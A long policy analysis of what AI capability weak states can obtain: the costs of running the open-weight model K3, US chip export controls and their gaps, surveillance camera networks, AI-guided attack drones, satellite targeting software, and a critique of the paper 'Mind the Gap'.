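K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. Moonshot trained K3 with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards so that it would work despite the rounding, according to an NVIDIA summary that draws on Moonshot's model card. Many open-weight models are released at higher precision, and users compress them afterwards, which reduces their quality somewhat. K3 already comes in four-bit form, so users have less room to compress it further.

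The download is slightly larger than 1.4 terabytes, at about 1.56 according to a post on Hugging Face. K3's number format, MXFP4, stores an extra eight-bit number for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot also keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, which probably explains the rest of the difference.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few at a time. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, and about 104 billion weights in all. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the chips have to hold every expert in case the next token needs different ones.

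The number of chips a state needs therefore depends on how much memory each one has. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes in total, too little to hold the weights. Sixteen H200s calculate at the same speed but have 141 gigabytes each, or almost 2.3 terabytes in total, which is enough for the weights and users' conversations. The Hugging Face post lists eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips or sixteen B200s as suitable set-ups.

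Renting sixteen H200s for a year at $3 an hour, towards the top of the usual range for this generation, would cost:

16 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $420,000

The number of people this system can serve depends on how they use the model, but it can be estimated roughly. Each time the system generates one token for each user, it has to read most of the weights from memory. Sixteen H200s can read about 77 terabytes a second, so in theory they could read all 1.56 terabytes of weights 49 times a second. If they manage 20 times a second in practice and serve 64 people at once, each person gets 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, and the system produces about 1,300 tokens a second in total.

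The chips could generate about 37 million tokens in an eight-hour working day. That is enough for about 12,000 answers if each takes 3,000 tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning. An office of about a thousand people could ask ten questions each a day, at a cost of $420 per person per year. The same chips would support fewer than 40 programmers if each ran an AI agent that generated a million tokens a day.

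Better software would raise these numbers. The same post reports that in tests on newer chips, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for each user, and 370 when a small helper model predicted the next few tokens for K3 to check. A well-run service could also handle more than 64 people at once, but a state with few engineers is more likely to configure its service badly, and it might then not manage even 64.

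Northflank (2026), a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips working together. At $3 an hour each, 64 H200s would cost $1.7 million a year. Moonshot presumably means this for commercial services with many customers, because eight to sixteen chips are enough to run a single copy of the model.

Most ministries would still find it cheaper to pay for the model by the token than to rent chips to run it. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output when it launched K3. The thousand-person office, using 37 million tokens on each of 250 working days, would pay about $140,000 a year, plus a charge for the text it sent in. Renting its own chips would cost three times as much, and they would sit idle every night. A state might accept the extra cost for privacy, or because it expects to lose its account one day.

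### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since late 2023 it has also required a licence to sell them anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on the US list of arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules.

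BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies could have bought as many chips as they wanted. BIS would normally have refused applications from 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which its government could have increased by making security commitments to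 the United States.

The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to wartime rationing and warned that companies in the same country would have to race each other for its allocation. The cap of 50,000 H100s could have hurt a state planning a huge data centre, such as the Emirates, but it would hardly have affected a poor state, which could not have paid for that many chips.

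Small buyers in the middle tier could each import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. An H200 purchase of the same total TPP would be enough to run more than a hundred copies of K3.

The rule also imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the closed weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it exempted published weights. This requirement would therefore not have affected a state that could download the model it needed.

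The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the older licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries was still in force a year later (Holland & Knight, 2026). In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that let operators who had otherwise followed the rules keep using chips already in data centres until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

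### The rule of November 2026

These rules clearly covered a Chinese company that bought chips in Malaysia, but it was doubtful whether they covered one that only rented them. In November 2026 BIS addressed remote access with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS (2026) explained that data centres in third countries should not become a way around the existing restrictions. The rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

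Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The requirement applies when the seller knows of this use or is aware that it is very likely. BIS will decide on applications case by case. The limit covers the combined computing power of data centres that share their work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting its chips between two connected buildings.

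Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about them, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A data centre that starts serving D:5 companies above the limit also needs its own licence, even if its chips arrived years earlier for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

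According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that acts as an intermediary by training models for a D:5 company or supplying models to one. A small hosting firm that ran K3 on rented chips for clients in D:5 countries could therefore use up part of a data centre's 12 million TPP.

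The rule has two notable gaps. Data centres need no licence if they supply computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, as online shops do, and report the arrangement. The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported.

The second main provision concerns smuggling. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. With these five, exports to about 45 countries need a licence whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The others include the D:5 countries and much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

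BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the country tiers and the control on closed weights. Most technologically weak states outside the 45 countries can therefore buy chips without an American licence, as long as they do not rent large amounts of computing power to D:5 companies.

Brazil and Indonesia are worse off than they would have been under the old AI Diffusion Rule. As a small customer, a Brazilian university could have bought two servers for K3 without a licence. It now has to apply for a licence, although an American cloud company can still put the same servers in São Paulo and rent them to the university. This exemption for American companies is likely to leave such countries more dependent on American providers.

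BIS may find some of this hard to defend in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Yet BIS now maintains that its rules have covered data centres whose main user is a D:5 company since 2023. Its lawyers may persuade a judge, but data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice have good grounds for complaint.

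### Governments and sanctions

Most descriptions of the 12 million TPP limit refer to "companies" from D:5 countries, which would leave out a ministry or an army. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) uses the broader word "entities" and includes those located in the listed countries. Both wordings cover state-owned companies. A ministry that rented chips in its own name might be able to argue that the limit did not apply to it, but a data centre that relied on this argument would take a large legal risk for one customer.

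Other American rules apply whatever the answer. Shipping any quantity of advanced chips to a D:5 country requires a licence, so the 12 million TPP threshold does not help a government there that wants to own its chips. The Commerce Department's Entity List and Military End-User List restrict sales to named organisations. Treasury sanctions bar American companies from most business with the governments of Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A rule that would extend the Commerce lists to companies at least half owned by a listed one is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *New Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web*.

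Country Group D:5 has 22 members, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). They include Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as poor and war-torn states such as Somalia and Sudan. American officials seem less worried about this second group. Their January 2026 conditions for selling some chips to China required exporters to list remote users from only eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (Federal Register (2026)).

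The November rule makes no such distinction, and it may unintentionally affect the poorest members. BIS appears to count all of a data centre's D:5 customers together. If Chinese companies already use most of the 12 million TPP limit, a Somali telephone company that wants sixteen chips could push the total over it. The operator would probably turn the company away rather than apply for a licence on its behalf.

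| State's position | Buying chips | Renting chips in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the listed countries, such as Malawi | No American licence | Unrestricted |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence, unless the recipient is American-owned | Unrestricted |
| D:5 country without wider sanctions | Licence for any quantity | Allowed up to the shared limit |
| D:5 country under broad sanctions, such as Iran | Licence for any quantity, normally refused | Most American companies cannot serve its government |

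### What 12 million TPP is enough for

The limit equals 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, according to National Law Review. To find out how much training that allows, one can divide the TPP by 16, the number of bits per operation. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and a training run typically gets about 40% of a chip's maximum speed:

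7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about half the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At the same rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than fifty years. The limit is therefore low enough to keep a D:5 company from training a frontier model in any one foreign data centre, unless BIS gives the operator a licence.

The rule would not stop a state with the necessary engineers from doing much smaller training runs. The H800 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 are about as fast as H100s, so a cluster at the limit, with 6.6 million chip-hours a year, could repeat V3's final training run in about five months.

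Running a downloaded model uses only a small fraction of the limit.

| Chips for one copy of K3 | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H200s | 253,000 | 2.1% |
| 8 B300s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| 16 B200s | 576,000 | 4.8% |
| 64 B300s, in line with Moonshot's advice | 3,456,000 | 29% |

With 758 H200s, a D:5 company could run 47 copies of K3, which would serve about 47,000 office workers by the estimate above. That would be enough for an army's intelligence branch, a tax authority or a large hospital group. Serving a million people who used K3 as heavily would take about 1,000 copies on 16,000 chips and cost about $420 million a year. The rule can therefore prevent a D:5 country from offering a top model to its whole population through a single foreign provider, although a smaller model would need far fewer chips.

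The limit is a much better barrier to training than to everyday use. BIS adds up computing power only within a data centre or a linked group, so a company could rent below the limit from each of several unconnected operators and might serve more users than it could through one. This would work well for inference, since each copy of K3 can answer its own users without contacting the others. It would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

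This is a reasonable result if the aim is to slow China's frontier laboratories, but it does little to keep capable models from sanctioned governments. BIS would have to set the limit about fifty times lower to catch a single copy of K3. Sellers and data centres would then have to investigate thousands of ordinary customers, and the limit would still not cover a model small enough to run on a laptop.

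### Diversion

Diversion means a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not legally have bought them. BIS chose the five added countries because it considers the risk of diversion higher there. It has also threatened to penalize governments that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from import restrictions to stricter licensing for the whole country.

Chips are being diverted despite the controls, though nobody outside the trade knows how many. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions repeated claims of black-market sales and the discovery of B300s in a data centre that China Telecom used. Nvidia may not sell B300s to China without a licence. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips but have not published evidence. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier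 AI model to download* reported the accusation.

Small orders of chips are easier to hide than large ones. A frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips, a building with its own power supply, and years of deliveries, all of which investigators can look for. Sixteen H200s fit in two servers and use about as much electricity as a small workshop. A sanctioned government that wants to run one copy of a strong model is therefore much harder to stop than one that wants to train its own.

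Export-control officials also face the problem that smuggled servers are easier to use than the centrifuge parts Libya bought from A. Q. Khan. Libya's engineers could not turn those parts into a working plant, but a server comes assembled and tested, and the instructions for running K3 on it are public. The buyer still gets no warranty, repairs or reliable source of replacements, and probably pays well above the market price. An intelligence agency could tolerate these drawbacks for a few years, but they would make it hard to run a service that millions of people relied on.

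### American and Chinese offers

The United States both restricts and promotes exports of computing power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications abroad. BIS repeated the aim of worldwide adoption of American technology when it announced the November rule.

The United Arab Emirates has benefited most clearly from this policy. Most chip sales there need a licence, but BIS's default is to approve them, and some approved organisations need no licence. The Emirates can pay for large data centres and has made political commitments in return. A poor state has less to offer, so it is more likely to get a subscription to an American cloud service, perhaps with some free credit, than a data centre of its own.

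China's offer centres on Huawei and its Ascend AI chips. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Huawei announced that the model ran on Ascend chips, as 张 reported. A government could therefore get a near-frontier model and the chips to run it without any American supplier.

American pressure makes using Huawei's Ascend chips less attractive. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using them anywhere could breach US export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. Malaysia's quick retreat from its Huawei-based system that month suggests that such warnings work on governments with a lot of American trade to lose, but Iran or North Korea would have little reason to care.

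Supply is the other obstacle. Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand at home, and Chinese developers still say they prefer Nvidia's chips, according to Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whom Pak interviewed. He thinks production could catch up from 2027. Until then, Huawei is unlikely to equip large data centres across Africa or Latin America, because Chinese customers are waiting. But one copy of K3 needs so few chips that a manufacturer with a long waiting list could still spare enough for a government that Beijing wanted to please.

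## Which surveillance and weapon systems with AI can a state buy ready-made?

States with few engineers can buy three kinds of finished product: city camera networks, drones that steer themselves at a target, and software that searches satellite images for vehicles. These products differ widely in price and in the strength of the evidence that they work.

### City camera networks

Companies sell city surveillance systems under the name "safe city" or "smart city". According to the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, a package often includes thousands of cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and a control room where police watch the footage. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reported from the institute's research that African governments have typically bought 2,000 to 5,000 cameras at a time.

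The software finds a face in the picture and converts it into a list of numbers, which changes little when the light or the person's expression changes. It compares this list with those in a database and alerts an officer if it finds a close enough match. Number plates are easier to recognise because the letters have known shapes. Staff in the control room can also link the footage to identity registers, driving licences and telephone records if the state keeps them in usable form.

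Prices vary widely with the size of the network. Uganda agreed to pay Huawei $126 million for a face-recognition system, according to Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). Ghana, Morocco and Zambia have each spent more than $250 million. In the newest count, eleven African countries have spent at least $2 billion in total, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries a research institute's announcement of its work. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. Spending per person was about $2 in Nigeria and about $360 in Mauritius.

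The real total for the eleven countries is higher, because governments often keep surveillance budgets secret. The researchers had no figures for two countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine. They belong to a network that campaigns for digital rights and oppose mass surveillance, which is a reason to treat their judgements with care but hardly affects the contract prices.

States can buy these systems on credit. Chinese banks lend governments money to buy from Chinese companies, and CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* describes Huawei's own financing programme. Mauritius obtained long-term credit from the Chinese government on condition that it hired Chinese firms. Feldstein thought that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have got the technology without such loans, which a government must repay whether or not the cameras work.

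Chinese firms dominate this market, but Japanese, American and British firms also sell in it. In 2019 Feldstein linked Huawei to AI surveillance in at least fifty countries, Japan's NEC to fourteen, and American companies as a group to thirty-two. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei worked on safe cities, NEC supplied face-recognition cameras, and the British arms company BAE sold mass-surveillance systems. A government can therefore usually find another seller if one refuses. Changing supplier is much harder once thousands of cameras feed one company's control room.

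### Counting the buyers

Steven Feldstein made the best-known list of states with AI surveillance. He and a few volunteers searched news reports, company websites and government documents country by country. They recorded whether the sources documented AI surveillance and, if so, which type, so a country with one working system counted the same as a country with fifty. Feldstein chose this yes-or-no coding because he thought there was too little public information to score how heavily each government used the technology.

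| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart or safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not counted | 38 |

The second edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), added "big data" tools and social media surveillance, so some of the increase from 75 to 97 probably comes from the wider definition. "Smart policing" covers software that uses data to direct patrols, predict crimes or support investigations.

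*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the surveillance trade publication IPVM, showed that some entries in Carnegie's index rested on ordinary cameras, including a Chinese installation from 2009 with no AI. IPVM also objected that the index missed a great many sales, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was offering AI cameras in virtually every country and anyone could buy a cheap face-recognition camera online. Feldstein corrected several entries. He replied to the second objection that he was interested in use at scale, and that a few cameras in a police station were a different matter from a thousand linked to a control room in the capital.

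IPVM's objection helps to distinguish buying a single camera from buying a whole network. Any police force with an internet connection and a credit card can buy a camera that recognises faces, but a city-wide network is still a large public works project. By Feldstein's count, fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan African countries had AI surveillance in 2019, compared with forty of the fifty largest military spenders. He found that military spending predicted adoption better than the type of government did, which suggests that money and administrative capacity still limited which states could buy it.

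#### Which states buy from China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, started from Feldstein's sources and built a much larger record of deals. They searched company websites and the news for every surveillance firm they could identify, used software to flag possible deals and had research assistants check them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including sales to private companies. They limited their analysis to the hundred largest economies, among which China had 238 export deals with 83 countries and the United States had 211 with 57.

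Richer countries also buy more of other advanced goods, so raw counts of surveillance deals are weak evidence of a particular demand for surveillance. The economists therefore compared these deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots, controlling for distance and the size of each economy. Relative to those products and to mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. For imports from the United States, the difference was close to zero.

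They also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies did not, and purchases of other Chinese technology did not rise with unrest. Surveillance AI purchases had not been rising before the unrest, so the economists suspected that the unrest caused them. If it did, that would strongly suggest that these governments buy the cameras to control unrest.

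The sample includes only large economies, so it leaves out many of the weakest states. Among the hundred countries included, strong democracies still averaged 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for the others, so political demand did not offset the advantage of being rich. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, far less than the African projects were worth, but the economists knew the price of only about 5% of the deals.

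### From contract to working system

These counts all rest largely on announcements. Feldstein himself warned that some governments' use of AI might be "more speculative than real", and described a Thai minister who boasted about a smart city in Phuket that turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

Evidence that these camera systems work is hard to find. Lahore, in the Pakistani province of Punjab, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and crime in the province rose or stayed flat over the next several years, according to *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022). The comparison is crude, because the figures cover the whole province and crime might have risen faster without the cameras. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Huawei claimed that its network of 1,800 high-definition cameras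 in Nairobi had greatly improved policing, but the claim comes from the company's own case study, which had no independent check.

The African researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of their eleven countries. This doesn't prove that the systems failed, but governments that had spent $2 billion on them would have had strong reason to publish evidence of success.

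Nigeria may be the most expensive example. *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme* (Diarra, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the country's House of Representatives was investigating a police camera network in the capital, and that important facts about it were still unknown. Nigeria had ordered a network for about $460 million from the Chinese company ZTE in 2010, years before face recognition became reliable. That is close to the $470 million in the African count, so both figures probably describe much the same purchase. If so, Nigeria ranks as Africa's largest buyer of AI surveillance mostly because of the contract under investigation.

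Malawi's communications regulator wants AI cameras in Blantyre, the commercial capital, to deter theft and other crime, but it has not published a price or said how many cameras it wants. iAfrica's *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre* reports that the network in Lilongwe, the political capital, has fallen behind schedule because people vandalise it and steal the cables.

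Face recognition also requires people to check its matches. Suppose a network compares 500,000 faces a day with a list of wanted persons and wrongly matches one face in 10,000, giving the police 50 false alerts a day. If five wanted people walk past and the software identifies all of them, 50 of the 55 alerts, or 91%, will still be wrong. An independent review of London's Metropolitan Police found that 81% of its system's matches were wrong, as one should expect when wanted people are rare. A force without enough officers to check each alert will either ignore the alerts or arrest the wrong people.

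Governments may also use cameras against political opponents. Mozambique has put them in places where the political opposition is concentrated, and critics of Zimbabwe's government fear that face recognition singles them out. Ugandan police said their cameras helped them trace people they arrested after protests in November 2020. Looking for a known opponent in recorded footage is easier than catching unknown thieves in a crowd, and even an error-prone system can frighten people away from a march. Sheena Greitens, a scholar of authoritarian politics whom Feldstein quotes, called rigorous evidence on the effect of Chinese surveillance systems abroad "thin to nonexistent", and this applies to repression as well as to crime.

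When a system does seem to help a government against its opponents, the seller's staff may be doing part of the work. *The Wall Street Journal* found that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia helped officials intercept opponents' messages and track their phones. These cases involved phones more than cameras, but the technicians' role resembled that of the Turkish contractors who flew drones for their customers.

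### Drones that guide themselves

The armed drones that Turkey and China export need a pilot to fly them over a radio link. In Ukraine, both sides jam these links, and a small attack drone often loses contact as it descends behind trees or buildings. Terminal guidance software takes over for this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the signal is lost.

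A drone needs very little intelligence to follow an object by camera. The software has to find the same object in each new picture and turn the drone to keep it in the centre. It doesn't need language or any knowledge of the world, and it has to work for only a few seconds. Recognising a type of object, such as a truck, takes somewhat more intelligence, but it is an ordinary image-recognition task on which civilian researchers have published for years.

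The difference in size from a frontier model is enormous. Freely available programs that detect objects in pictures can have as few as 3 million weights, while Kimi K3 has about 900,000 times as many. Such a program needs about 9 billion operations per picture, so at 30 pictures a second it needs:

9 × 10⁹ × 30 = 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations a second

An H100 chip can do more than 3,000 times that. The small computers in warehouse robots and security cameras are powerful enough, and they sell for a few hundred dollars or less.

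Export controls on large AI chips therefore do not restrict this capability. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried a Chinese minicomputer with a processor from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family. Nvidia rates one of the cheaper Orin processors at 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is at most 536 on the TPP scale used in US export controls, a thirtieth of the H100's score. Russia cannot legally buy even these processors, but they are civilian parts that factories around the world order in bulk.

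#### What the guidance costs and what it adds

Small attack drones without AI, which pilots fly using video goggles, cost around $400 to $500 each in Ukraine. The clearest public price for adding AI guidance comes from Auterion, an American-German company. In July 2025 it announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 a kit. The contract may also cover software and support, and Ukrainian firms make simpler modules for much less.

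Performance claims are less reliable than prices. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in March 2025 that self-guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, so one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. Manufacturers make similar claims for their own products. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial that kept pilots, targets and jamming the same. Self-guided drones may have gone to better units, or units that chose easier targets.

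The starting figure matters as much as the final one. Researchers at the British defence institute RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so perhaps 20–40% did reach them. At $500 a drone, a hit would then cost between $1,250 and $2,500 in equipment. With a $1,500 kit and a 75% hit rate, it would cost:

($500 + $1,500) ÷ 0.75 ≈ $2,700

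On these numbers, Auterion's kit saves no money. With a $100 module, the same calculation gives $800, a large saving. The expensive kit may still be worth buying if it hits targets that jamming would otherwise protect, or if it lets a pilot with two weeks' training do as well as a veteran. An army with few trained pilots would value the second benefit most. But the Ukrainian evidence comes from a country with thousands of engineers who rewrite drone software as soon as the enemy changes its jamming.

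#### Use outside Ukraine

Many poorer states and armed groups use drones, but there is much less evidence that they use AI guidance. In Sudan, the army has flown Iranian and Turkish drones, and the rival Rapid Support Forces have used drones to strike cities far from the front, including Port Sudan in May 2025. In the Sahel, governments have bought Turkish drones flown by pilots on the ground, while rebels and jihadist groups have adapted small commercial ones. Iran has given the Houthi movement in Yemen long-range attack drones, which mostly use satellite and inertial navigation to fly to coordinates set before launch.

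Weapons guided by preset coordinates can hit fixed targets such as a port or an oil depot without recognition software. Public reports about these wars up to 2025 mostly describe such weapons or drones steered by a pilot. Some of the newer drones may have had target-tracking software, because manufacturers increasingly fit it as standard. Outsiders would have trouble telling, because the wreckage looks the same whether a pilot or software steered the drone into a truck.

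### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an AI weapon has attacked people on its own concerns Libya, one of the weakest states to have had such a weapon. In March 2020 the Tripoli government's forces, with Turkish help, drove back the army of rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later the United Nations panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. It said the drones included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target.

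The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. In May 2021, newspapers around the world reported that, for the first time, a robot might have killed people without human orders.

The panel's text supports less than that. It gives good grounds to believe that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo, and it lists them among the weapons that attacked the convoys. But it does not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or state that one killed anybody. The sentence about programming could describe either what the weapon could do or how its users had set it on that occasion. The panel published no flight logs or operators' testimony that would settle which.

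The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's ability to work autonomously. After the news reports, the company's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the controversy and legal and political reasons to play it down afterwards, so neither statement is strong evidence by itself.

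It seems fair to conclude that the weapon was there and was probably used, but that nobody outside the units involved knows whether it attacked without supervision. For the question of who can obtain such weapons, its presence matters more than whether it was supervised. A government that controlled only part of its country received an advanced loitering munition about as soon as anyone, because its ally Turkey wanted it to win. It could not have made the weapon itself and depended on Turkey for the next delivery.

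### Software that finds targets

Before a drone can attack, somebody has to find a target. The military term for this work is ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). A state with no satellites can now buy much of the data it needs for this.

In November 2022 the Russian mercenary company Wagner agreed to pay a Chinese firm more than $30 million for two observation satellites and a supply of images, according to a contract that the news agency AFP obtained. Wagner was then fighting in Ukraine and working for the governments of Mali and the Central African Republic. In April 2025 the US State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of supplying images that helped the Houthis attack American ships. The company denied the accusation. If it is true, a movement that rules one of the world's poorest countries had access to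 images that only a few governments could have taken a generation ago.

Software that marks vehicles or aircraft in satellite images is easy to obtain. Researchers publish image-recognition models, and in 2018 the Pentagon released a collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects, partly to encourage better software for disaster relief. A few engineers could adapt such a model to locate truck-shaped objects in images from a satellite's last pass. They could not use it to determine whose truck it was or whether it had since driven away.

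To answer those questions at the speed of a battle, an army needs a system that combines satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and soldiers' reports. Few companies sell one. The American firm Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System. The US Army signed a $480 million contract for it in 2024, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Palantir has also supplied Ukraine. The company chooses to sell mainly to the United States and its partners, so a sanctioned state has no prospect of buying the system. A poor neutral state would struggle to pay for it.

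Customers can also lose access quickly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for several days and suspended Ukrainian accounts on the US government's system for commercial satellite images. The cameras in Nairobi would keep recording if Huawei withdrew, at least until parts failed, but an army that relies on fresh satellite images would have no new ones by the day after its supplier cut it off.

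### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that governments were focused on the wrong military danger. Armies were already using AI to select people to kill, while officials worried that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper's leading examples are the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy systems that Israel used in Gaza, and it predicts that commercial models will spread similar abilities to many more users.

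A 2023 American order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no model then exceeded that number, that smaller models could match larger ones, and that a narrow military model might need very little compute. They also thought keeping weights secret was futile, because attackers can query a model through its public service and use the answers to recover some of its training data or build an imitation.

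The authors think data is the remaining thing to control. Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of text and pictures about real people. Because the models retain traces of this information, the authors argue, they link data collected for advertising to a military target list. The authors know of no reliable way to remove the traces afterwards, so they recommend keeping personal data out of training, and possibly keeping commercial models out of military systems altogether. Commercial models also make those systems vulnerable in new ways, since an enemy could plant misleading material on web pages that a developer later uses for training.

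The argument about compute thresholds has held up well. No Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by October 2026, so a government could download a very capable one that the threshold didn't cover. The argument is even stronger for terminal guidance, because a model with a few million weights is below any threshold anyone has proposed.

The paper's main examples, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, fit the other half of its argument poorly. The paper acknowledges that they are not foundation models, and Israel's army, which has some of the best engineers in the world, built them itself. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024, from interviews with intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army replied that Lavender was only a database for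 cross-checking intelligence. On either account, Lavender depended on data from years of detailed surveillance of Gaza's population, which no commercial model contains.

The paper's example of smart glasses has the same difficulty. Somebody linked a pair of camera glasses to a service that searches the internet for matching faces, and a language model then worked out the stranger's name and job from the pages it found. The face-search service identified the stranger, while the language model saved the user a few minutes of reading. Removing every name from the model's training data would not have prevented this, because the names were on the web pages.

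Khlaaf and colleagues probably also overstate how much an attacker can extract from a model. One study they cite for stealing models through public access, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted only a single layer. Imitating a model through distillation is a more serious route, but it requires engineers whom weak states lack.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence, although their papers did not show that any unit was using it. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli army's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen steeply after October 2023. The army used it largely to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which analysts could compare with the output of the army's own targeting systems.

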